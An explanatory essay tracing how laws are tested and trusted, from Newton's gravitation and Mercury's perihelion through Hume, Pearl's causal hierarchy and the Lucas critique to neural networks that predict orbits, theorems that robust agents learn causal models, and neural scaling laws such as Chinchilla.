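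Real orbits are not quite circles, and no observation is exact, so Newton also needed reasoning that small errors would not invalidate. He did not infer the inverse-square law from the planets' elliptical orbits, although people often think he did. Stan, Smeenk and Schliesser explain why in *Theory, Evidence, Data*. If a body moves in an ellipse around an attracting body at one focus, a point to one side of the centre, the force on it must follow an inverse-square law. If the attracting body is at the centre, the force must instead grow in proportion to the distance. Even Mercury's orbit is only about 2% narrower than it is long, so a slight error about the Sun's position could lead to a different law.

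He looked instead at whether the orbits themselves turn. Suppose that the force varies as rⁿ. Newton proved that on a nearly circular orbit, a planet travels through this angle between one farthest point from the Sun and the next:

360° / √(3 + n)

If n is −2, the angle is exactly 360°, and the farthest point stays where it is. If n were −2.01, the angle would be about 361.8°, and after a hundred orbits the farthest point would have moved halfway round the Sun. Astronomers had seen no such shift. Here a small error in the observations leads to only a small error in n, so Newton could get from a rough observation both a law and a limit on how wrong it could be. Hume's account of mixed mathematics doesn't mention that mathematics can help in this way.

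### Seven formulas for the same planets

Around 1680, astronomers had several ways of calculating planetary orbits. George Smith's *Closing the Loop* lists seven that Newton knew about. All seven used ellipses, and they differed mainly in how they placed a planet on its ellipse at a given time. Kepler used the rule that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Ismaël Boulliau and Thomas Streete used a geometrical construction, and Vincent Wing at first made the planet turn steadily about a point that itself moved back and forth. All the methods were accurate to about five arc-minutes, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, so astronomers could not choose between them by seeing which fitted best.

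Newton came to think that none of the formulas for the planets' motions could be exactly right. If the planets all attract one another, each follows a slightly different path on each orbit, and he doubted that any human mind could calculate all these motions together. Several formulas would therefore always fit the observations about equally well.

Smith reads the whole of the *Principia* as a response to this problem. According to Newton's theory, Kepler's area rule would be exactly true if nothing but the Sun pulled on the planet. The rival rules would not be exact even then. An astronomer who takes the law of gravitation to be exact can therefore treat any departure from Kepler's rule as a sign that something else is acting on the planet. If he has chosen a formula only because it fits the observations, a departure may just mean that the formula is wrong.

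### Testing a law by what is left over

It is natural to suppose that astronomers tested Newton's law by predicting where the planets would be and then looking. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw a difficulty with this. Every such prediction assumes that no forces are at work except those in the calculation, and the law of gravitation doesn't include that assumption. For most of the two centuries after the *Principia*, some planet or moon was not where astronomers had calculated it should be, and they did not give up the law. On Smith's account they were testing it in another way:

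1. They calculated an orbit from the law and all the influences they knew of.
2. They looked for a systematic difference between the calculation and the observations.
3. They looked for a physical source of the difference.
4. They checked that this source had other effects too, so that they were not inventing it just to save the law.
5. They added it to the calculation and started again, usually with a smaller difference to explain.

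The law would fail if a difference persisted and nobody could find a source for it that was compatible with the law.

Sometimes a prediction differed from observation because of a mistake in the mathematics. The Moon's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's calculation accounted for only half of this. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut got the same result in the 1740s and proposed adding a small term to the law of gravitation. In 1749 he found that including small quantities he had left out of his calculation supplied the missing half.

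Uranus was a better test. William Herschel discovered it in 1781, and by the mid-1840s it was about 120 arc-seconds from its calculated place. The pull of Jupiter and Saturn disturbs Uranus by more than this, so nobody could have seen the pattern in the discrepancy clearly without first subtracting their effects. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to produce that pattern, and astronomers found Neptune. Both men had the planet's mass and the shape of its orbit badly wrong. They got its position right mainly because Neptune had passed close to Uranus in 1821, in the middle of the period the observations covered. The case for Neptune therefore soon rested on other evidence, namely that it showed a disc in a telescope, had a moon, and slightly disturbed Saturn's motion.

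A less famous case is even better evidence for the law. By 1919 Ernest Brown had completed a theory of the Moon's motion with more than 1,400 separate terms for the effects of gravity, but the Moon still differed from its predicted position by up to 15 arc-seconds, an error that rose and fell over about 225 years. An unknown force might have been acting on the Moon, or the Earth might have been spinning unevenly. Astronomers then told the time by the Earth's rotation, so an uneven spin would make every other body seem out of place in the same rhythm, in proportion to how fast it moves across the sky. Mercury's average motion is about a third of the Moon's, and in 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found the same rhythm in Mercury's motion at about a third of the size, with smaller versions for Venus and the Sun. Atomic clocks have since confirmed that the Earth's rotation varies.

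The leftover pattern was visible only because the 1,400 terms were nearly right, since errors in many of them would have hidden it. As Smith points out, the evidence for the law was therefore stronger than if Brown's calculation had matched the observations from the start. A perfect match might have come from adjusting the masses and orbits to fit the observations.

Some differences between prediction and observation have mundane sources. For decades astronomers searched for another planet to explain small errors in the predicted motion of Uranus. In 1993 Myles Standish recalculated the orbit using a better value for Neptune's mass, and the errors disappeared.

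### Forty-three arc-seconds

The law finally failed this test with Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, appears from the Earth to move by about 5,600 arc-seconds a century. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis causes most of this, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of the remaining 575 or so. Le Verrier reported in 1859 that some of the motion was still unexplained, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb put the unexplained part at 43 arc-seconds a century.

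Astronomers proposed many sources for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit but found no independent evidence for any of them. They never found the supposed planet Vulcan, and measurements showed that the Sun was not flattened enough to explain the discrepancy. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the law of gravity itself, by raising the power of the distance from 2 to about 2.00000016. This fitted Mercury's orbit, and Newcomb used it in his tables for all four inner planets. But in 1903 Brown showed that the Moon's orbit allowed an increase of no more than about 0.00000004, which ruled out Hall's value.

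Einstein's theory of gravity makes an orbit turn even if the Sun is the only thing acting on the planet. The extra angle per orbit, in radians, is very nearly:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury the angle per orbit is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.10 arc-seconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which brings the total to 43 arc-seconds. The formula has no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer. An unfinished version of his theory had given him only 18 arc-seconds.

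In 1915 the new theory fitted the other planets badly. Newcomb's figures left about 9 arc-seconds a century unexplained for Mars, and Einstein's theory predicted only about 1. Einstein suspected the figures, and later measurements supported him. The table compares Newcomb's correction, which he chose to fit Mercury, with Einstein's prediction and these later measurements, all in arc-seconds per century:

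| Planet | Newcomb's correction | Einstein's prediction | Later measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.11 ± 0.45 |
| Venus | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 10.45 | 3.84 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

Newcomb's correction and Einstein's theory did about equally well on Mercury, the planet Newcomb had used to choose his correction. His correction was far too large for Earth and Mars, which he had not used to choose it.

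The 43 arc-seconds could count against Newton's law even though astronomers had used the same law to calculate the 532 that they subtracted. Smith argues that Newton's and Einstein's theories almost agree around the planets, where gravity is weak and nearly constant in time, so the 532 arc-seconds are the same in either theory, to well within the accuracy of the measurements. By explaining the remainder, Einstein also gave astronomers more reason to trust the Newtonian calculation of the rest.

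Smith thinks that knowledge of which details of the solar system affect the planets' motions, and by how much, survived the change from Newton's theory to Einstein's. This knowledge is more specific than Newton's equations. Neptune still pulls Uranus off course, and the uneven rotation of the Earth still makes the Moon appear out of place. Einstein added further details, such as the curvature of space, without removing any of these. The belief that Newton's law is exact and holds everywhere did not survive, nor did his assumption that people everywhere could in principle agree on which events happen at the same time.

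### How much can precise agreement establish?

Duhem thought that even the most precise agreement with experiment leaves a law's truth undecided. He held that every law of physics is approximate, so that it "cannot be, for the strict logician, either true or false", and that any other law that fits the same experiments equally well is just as acceptable. In 1903, for example, an astronomer could not have determined from the Moon's motion whether the power of the distance in the law of gravity was 2 or 2.00000001.

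Kyle Stanford pointed out that Einstein's theory would have fitted the same evidence as Newton's. This makes Duhem's point more serious, because the two theories differ by much more than a decimal place. Smith accepts this and adds that people could not have detected how the evidence misled them, because it came almost entirely from places where gravity is weak and nearly constant.

Smith replies that a rival theory has to do more than fit the observations. If a future theory denied that Neptune disturbs Uranus, or that Jupiter and Saturn disturb each other, its supporters would have to call it a coincidence that astronomers who subtracted these supposedly unreal effects kept uncovering smaller patterns, and that those patterns turned out to have sources that could be confirmed in other ways. A theory that keeps the old conclusions about which bodies disturb which, as Einstein's does, avoids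 this problem. Smith doesn't claim that any evidence could permanently rule out a theory that denies these disturbances.

Duhem seems right about the exact form of a law and about what gravity is, since Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about both yet fit most of the same observations. But his argument gives little reason to doubt that Neptune pulls on Uranus. That conclusion requires the law to be only roughly right over a limited range, and the evidence for that is very strong.

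Even a very accurate law can include parts that have hardly been tested. According to Stan and colleagues, there was ample evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but only weak evidence that it depends on the masses of both bodies. Astronomers worked out a planet's mass from the accelerations it produced, and then used that mass to calculate accelerations. They would have got nearly the same orbits if the strength of a planet's pull had nothing to do with how much matter it contained. From the later nineteenth century, physicists provided decisive evidence by varying the attracting masses in laboratory experiments.

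Greater precision can also end an agreement between measurements. Perrin's value for Avogadro's number agreed with the others he collected when most of them were uncertain by 10% or more. Smith and Raghav Seth found that physicists rejected his measurements within a decade of his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, because more precise methods kept giving a different value. The case for molecules survived because those methods agreed with one another much more closely than Perrin's had. Smith is reluctant to assume that other sciences can build up evidence as astronomers did for gravity, and thinks someone would have to study each one's history to find out.

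### Can mathematics find laws by itself?

Newton started from observations, but physicists have sometimes made discoveries by following an equation. The physicist Eugene Wigner discussed such successes in a 1960 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*. He noted that Newton could check the law of gravitation to only about 4%, yet it proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. He also cited quantum mechanics, whose founders based their rules largely on simple cases. When others later applied those rules to helium, which has two electrons, the results agreed with experiment to about one part in ten million. Wigner thought physicists had got something out of the equations that they had not put in, and he called this a miracle that nobody understood.

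The British physicist Paul Dirac provided perhaps the best example. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity, which relates a particle's energy E to its momentum p and mass m by:

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

Taking the square root gives two answers, one positive and one negative. In everyday problems we throw away an answer that makes no physical sense, such as a field with a negative width. Dirac could not discard the negative energies, because in quantum mechanics an electron could jump from a positive energy to a negative one. He proposed that electrons already fill almost all the negative states, and that an empty state would look like a particle with a positive charge. At first he took this particle to be the proton. Other physicists objected that it would need the same mass as the electron, whereas a proton is about 1,800 times heavier.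 In 1931 he instead predicted a new particle, now called the positron. Carl Anderson found it the next year in photographs of cosmic rays, without having set out to test Dirac's idea.

Dirac's prediction of the positron relied on experiment as well as mathematics, because his equation combined two theories that physicists already had good experimental reasons to accept. Even with the equation, he first mistook the new particle for a proton. In the 1931 paper that predicted the positron, he also showed that quantum mechanics allows isolated magnetic poles, a north without a south, and that their existence would explain why electric charge comes in equal units. He remarked that it would be surprising if nature made no use of them. Physicists have searched for such poles ever since and have not confirmed one.

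Other beautiful ideas have been wrong. In 1596 Kepler proposed that there are six planets because the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit into the gaps between their orbits. There are only five such solids, so his theory ruled out a seventh planet, but Herschel later found one. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, in which the electromagnetic force and the two nuclear forces are aspects of a single force. It elegantly explained why the charges of the proton and the electron balance exactly. It also implied that protons decay, and physicists estimated their average lifetime at no more than about 10³¹ years.

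That is much longer than the age of the universe, but 3,300 tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, so roughly a hundred of them should decay each year. Physicists watched that much water in a salt mine in Ohio, and in 1983 they reported that in 80 days they had seen no decays of the kind the theory made most likely. A larger detector in Japan has since shown that if protons do decay in this way, their average lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years.

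People who argue from Dirac's success that elegance is a guide to truth need to count these failures too. Wigner warned that false theories, including Ptolemy's astronomy and Bohr's early model of the atom, had given alarmingly accurate results. The experiment in Ohio did not refute every grand unified theory, since more complicated versions allow the proton to live longer. But if theorists can lengthen the predicted lifetime whenever an experiment finds no decays, that result is little evidence about whether such theories are true.

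## When a law can be trusted without its cause

Astronomers relied on Newton's law of gravitation for two centuries without knowing what causes gravity. It worked well because they mostly used it under conditions in which they had tested it. Hume gives a simple example of what can happen when people apply a law outside such conditions in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, a section of the *Treatise*.

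His seventh rule concerns effects that grow and shrink with their causes. He writes that we should suppose each part of the cause produces its own part of the effect, but that we should not conclude this from only a few experiments. A certain amount of heat is pleasant, and less heat gives less pleasure, but it doesn't follow that more heat will always give more, because beyond some point the pleasure turns to pain.

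Suppose someone puts her hand in water at 25, 30 and 35 °C and likes it better each time. The law that warmer water feels better fits all her experience, but if she extends it to 60 °C she will scald herself. She could find the law's limit by warming the water gradually. She could also predict it if she knew that skin has separate nerve endings for warmth and pain, and that many of the pain endings start to respond at about 43 °C.

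Hume recommends more experiments because every event has many circumstances, and we have to vary them to learn which ones the effect depends on. He expects this to be harder in "moral" subjects (the study of human thought and conduct), where the circumstances are more complicated and harder to observe.

### The same figures in two towns

A regularity can also mislead people within its usual range if they use it to predict the result of an intervention, a change someone makes to one part of a system from outside. For example, two imaginary towns, Northam and Southam, each have 1,000 people, half of whom take a daily walk. In each town, 400 of the 500 walkers sleep well, as do 100 of the 500 others.

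Walking makes people sleep well in Northam but has no effect on sleep in Southam. Of Southam's 1,000 people, 500 have back pain, which stops them walking and keeps most of them awake, so that 100 of them sleep well. The other 500 all walk, and 400 of them sleep well.

Now suppose each town's council gets everyone to walk. In Northam, 800 people will sleep well. In Southam, the number will stay at 500, because the people with back pain will still have it.

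| | Northam | Southam |
|---|---|---|
| Walkers who sleep well | 80% | 80% |
| Non-walkers who sleep well | 20% | 20% |
| People who sleep well if the council makes everyone walk | 80% | 50% |

Anyone who guesses how people sleep from whether they walk will be right 80% of the time in either town. A researcher could not tell the towns apart with a larger survey, but could with an experiment. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide who walks, 80% of walkers and 20% of non-walkers will still sleep well in Northam. In Southam, half of each group will sleep well, because the coin toss does not depend on who has back pain.

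Hume defines a cause as an object that another regularly follows, and treats this as equivalent to a different claim, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Good sleep goes with walking equally often in both towns, but only in Northam would walkers sleep worse if they didn't walk.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

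- **Association:** How likely is a person who walks to sleep well?
- **Intervention:** How likely would a person be to sleep well if we made her walk?
- **Counterfactuals:** Would this woman, who walked and slept well, have slept well without the walk?

Pearl writes the probability in the first question as P(sleep | walk), which is 0.8 in both towns. He writes the probability in the second question as P(sleep | do(walk)), which is 0.8 in Northam and 0.5 in Southam.

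*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem. According to this theorem, knowing the answer to every question about association is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. "Almost never" is meant in the mathematical sense, since exceptions require the probabilities to take very special values.

Similarly, knowing the result of an intervention may not settle a counterfactual. In the coin-toss experiment in Southam, half the walkers and half the non-walkers sleep well. This would happen if walking affected nobody, as I have described Southam, but also if it helped half the people and harmed the other half. A woman who walked and slept well would have slept well without walking in the first case, but not in the second.

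People can sometimes use a survey to predict the effect of an intervention if they add assumptions. Suppose a doctor knows that back pain is the only thing that influences both walking and sleep. She can estimate how walking affects sleep among people with back pain by comparing those who walk with those who don't. But her knowledge that nothing else influences both is knowledge about causes, and she did not get it from the survey.

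### Laws that survive an intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposes that a causal regularity must be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the supposed cause. The intervention must affect the outcome only through that cause. If a council handed out painkillers along with walking shoes, it would not be testing whether walking helps people sleep, because the painkillers could also help.

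Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law fails for large stretches, but Woodward still counts it as causal because, within its range, we can use it to control how far a spring stretches.

We can test for invariance without knowing the mechanism. Boyle squeezed the air in his tube by pouring in mercury, so he had evidence about what happens when someone changes a gas's pressure, although he knew nothing about molecules. Kepler could not do this with planets. Newton's theory implies that the constant k in Kepler's third law, T² = kr³, equals 4π²/GM, where M is the Sun's mass. The law would therefore still give the right year for a planet moved to a different orbit, but if the Sun's mass doubled, k would halve and the old value would give the wrong year for every planet.

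### When people respond to a policy

The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem for economic policy in 1976. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists thought governments could choose a little more inflation in return for a little less unemployment. Lucas argued that such a regularity reflects what people expect, and that a new policy can change those expectations.

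Suppose, with figures chosen for illustration, that unemployment U depends on how far inflation I exceeds the inflation E that people expected, all in per cent:

U = 6 − 0.5(I − E)

When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake part of the rise for higher demand for their own products and hire more workers. As long as people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation will have 5% unemployment. A government that looks only at past data may decide to keep inflation at 4% permanently. People will come to expect 4%, and unemployment will return to 6%.

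In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off between unemployment and inflation would not last, but oil prices had also risen sharply by 1975, so that year's figures are not a clean test of their explanation.

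Unexpected inflation in the example does reduce unemployment, but the trade-off fails because the policy changes something else that the trade-off depends on. The link between walking and sleep in Southam failed because walking there never caused good sleep.

Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, but it is hard to know which things those are. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that when American monetary policy changed, some models built this way had been less stable than older models that extended past patterns.

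### A network that predicts orbits

Researchers can study the same problem in neural networks, where they have the advantage of choosing the law behind the training data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict what came next in each record. The network had 109 million weights, and the training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units in which it reads its input.

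The network predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is a measure of accuracy that equals 1 when every prediction is exact.)

The researchers next trained the network a little further, to give the force on a planet instead of its next position. They supplied the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and the network's answers for the other positions were poor. They repeated the test on about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's m₁m₂/r². One was:

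F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

It does not even contain the distance.

To check the procedure, Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The comparison favours the simple model, because the network received only positions, and a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit. But the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test system, so it mainly had to learn how force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a wrong formula.

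Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned their order only roughly, so it could not measure distances accurately enough to calculate gravity. Liu's team supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use.

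In Newton's theory, two positions are enough if the interval Δt between them is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which depends only on where the planet is now. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull.

Liu and colleagues then tried to estimate the force on the planet, and the size and shape of its elliptical orbit, from the network's internal activity. The table gives the approximate R² of these estimates.

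| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to have worked like Kepler when given 100 past positions, fitting an ellipse to them and extending it, and more like Newton when given only two. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions, because a long record reduces the effect of noise. Training a network to predict as accurately as possible may therefore make it less likely to learn Newton's law.

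These results show that a transformer can represent the force, but they support Vafa's more general finding that a network can predict very well without representing the force accurately. Liu's team used a simpler set of orbits and a different test, and knew which quantities to look for. Also, being able to read a quantity from a network does not prove that the network uses it.

The difference between the two networks should matter most if something disturbs the planet. After a passing body knocks it off course, its two latest positions are enough to apply Newton's law, whereas a record of 100 positions mixes the old orbit with the new one. A change in the Sun would be harder to handle. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the Earth would swing in to a third of its present distance, and its year would shrink to about 141 days. Neither network was trained for this, because every simulated sun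 had the same mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a system that has learned the mechanism can predict very unfamiliar cases.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Nothing disturbed the planets in Vafa's simulations, so the network could do its task without learning what would happen if something did. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent, meaning a system that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, must learn causes to perform well under enough different interventions.

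The two towns illustrate how the proof works. Suppose an agent guesses whether a randomly chosen person will sleep well, and scores a point for each correct guess. An experimenter announces that she will make the person walk with probability p, and otherwise keep him awake all night. In Northam, his chance of sleeping well is 0.8p, so the agent should guess "well" if p is above 0.625. In Southam, the chance is 0.5p, which is never more than one half, so the agent never does better by guessing "well". A good agent must therefore guess differently in the two towns, even though no survey could reveal a difference between them. The experimenter can work out what walking does to sleep by finding the value of p at which the agent changes its guess.

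The general theorem says that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the agent's best decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its score. The model includes which variables influence which, and how strongly. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent makes the best decision under every intervention of a broad class on the environment's variables, including ones it cannot observe, and under random mixtures of these interventions.
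- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent's decision does not itself change the environment.

No real agent always makes the best decision, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the causal model's errors are at most proportional to the shortfall, and the model may leave out weak influences. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To judge at once which patients are most at risk, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

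The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions. It does not show that the agent consults a causal model when it decides, or that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't settle whether walking causes good sleep, no training method can settle it without further assumptions.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, cover agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment, where each goal may have up to n steps. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate compared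 with the best possible agent. From the agent's choices, one can estimate P with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is one half and the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If it does as well as possible on goals of up to 5,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its action need not have learned these probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

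Richens and colleagues also found that an agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. If two things always change together, an agent can often plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge only when someone might change one of them separately.

### How much of the cause a prediction needs

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on sailors with scurvy, and the two men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The British navy began to issue lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships, although nobody knew what in the juice prevented it. Many people thought it was the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made most voyages shorter, so few people noticed the difference until crews on long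 polar expeditions developed scurvy.

The navy could have trusted its rule as long as it kept buying the same lemons and treating the juice the same way. To predict what would happen with limes, it needed to know that the juice works through a substance that limes have less of, but not why the body requires that substance, vitamin C, or why atoms combine to form it.

A prediction therefore requires knowledge of the causes that an expected change might affect. Deeper causes matter only if they might change too. An astronomer who calculates next year's eclipses needs the strength of gravity to stay the same, but knowing why gravity has that strength would not make her calculation more accurate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that an AI system's model of an environment need not capture every aspect of it.

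It can be hard to tell in advance which changes matter. Richens and Everitt's agent knows which intervention has taken place, but people often don't. In the nineteenth century, "lime juice" could mean the juice of lemons or limes, so the navy had little reason to think it had changed the remedy.

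## Scaling laws and their missing explanation

The navy could rely on lemon juice without knowing what was in it, as long as the juice didn't change. Companies that train large neural networks similarly rely on scaling laws. A large network may cost so much that they can train it only once, so they use these formulas to predict its loss beforehand, although nobody has a settled explanation of why the formulas hold.

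### From small networks to a large one

To make a scaling law, researchers train many small networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and record the loss that each one reaches. They fit a formula to the results and use it to calculate the loss of a much larger network. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When data were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of weights N like this:

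L ∝ 1/N^0.076

Mathematicians call a formula of this kind a power law, and 0.076 is its exponent. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by about 5%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks, with up to 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula that covers size and data together:

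L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. It is supposed to measure how unpredictable the text itself is.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of weights.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of data.

The fit supplies E, A, B and the exponents α and β. For a network with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the constants that Hoffmann's team published give:

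L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A network with this loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan's team had advised companies with ten times as much computing power to make their networks 5.5 times as large but to use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which meant that existing networks were too large for the data they had learned from. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computing as an earlier network, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

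The two teams disagreed partly because they ran their experiments differently. Training usually works best if the steps shrink gradually and become small just as the data run out. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for shrinking the steps in every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be. They also worked mostly with much smaller networks than the other team.

### The same data, different constants

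Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula by recovering 240 of Hoffmann's results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly. One reason was rounding, since the team had found β to be 0.2849 but printed 0.28. The other was that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The table compares the predictions for Chinchilla:

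| | Hoffmann, as published | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit by Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for size, α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss that would remain, E | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict losses within 3% of each other, but they differ on how much of that loss could be removed. On Hoffmann's unrounded figures, more weights and data could still lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.23, and on the refit by only 0.16. It would therefore be rash to treat either value of E as a measurement of how unpredictable human writing is. The refit does remove an inconsistency. Hoffmann's fitted formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale, while the paper's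 other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The refitted formula also gives about 20.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has supported Hoffmann's practical advice more than the exact formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines size and data differently. On one collection of training runs, its errors in predicting the effect of more weights or more data were less than half those of Hoffmann's formula.

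Even people who agree on the formula may get very different forecasts from it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They used each set of constants to calculate the computing power needed to reach a certain loss, well beyond the largest run in the data. The highest answer was between 14 and 146 times the lowest, depending on the set of runs. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still gave answers that differed by a factor of about 75.

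Astronomers around 1680 had a similar problem with their seven formulas for the planets, until Newton's theory gave them a reason to prefer one. A theory of neural networks could help in the same way if it predicted the exponents before anyone fitted a curve.

### Where the exponents might come from

One explanation starts from the number of ways in which data can vary. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but if only the angle of the head and the brightness of the lamp change, two numbers are enough to specify it. Such photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 2. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent for size from the intrinsic dimension, d. In simplified form, the argument runs:

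1. A network with N weights can divide the possible inputs into about N regions and handle each region separately.
2. In d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks as 1/N^(1/d).
3. If the network replaces the true curve within each region by a straight line, its error is proportional to the square of the region's width.
4. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as 1/N^(4/d).

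The predicted exponent is therefore about 4/d. To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks that had random weights, which let them vary the dimension. They measured the dimension and the exponent separately, and the relationship between the two matched the prediction. They also tested the prediction on image classifiers and language models.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, traces the exponents for both size and data to the intrinsic dimension. Bahri's team also merged the categories in an image-sorting task into broader ones. The exponent for data did not change, as one would expect if it depends on the images and not on the categories.

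The explanation is harder to check for language, because the dimension it requires depends on which scaling law one uses. Text would need to have about 53 dimensions under Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, but between 11 and 12 under Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's formula. Much of the gap arises because Hoffmann's formula includes a constant E and Kaplan's does not.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the exponent to how often a network needs each of its skills. In this model, knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and a network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the kth most frequently used piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after a network has learned n pieces, the combined frequency of the remaining ones is proportional to 1/n^α. If each piece also takes up the same number of weights,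 the extra loss of a network with N weights falls as 1/N^α. For example, if the frequencies fall as 1/k^1.5, the exponent is 0.5, and a network needs four times as many weights to halve its extra loss.

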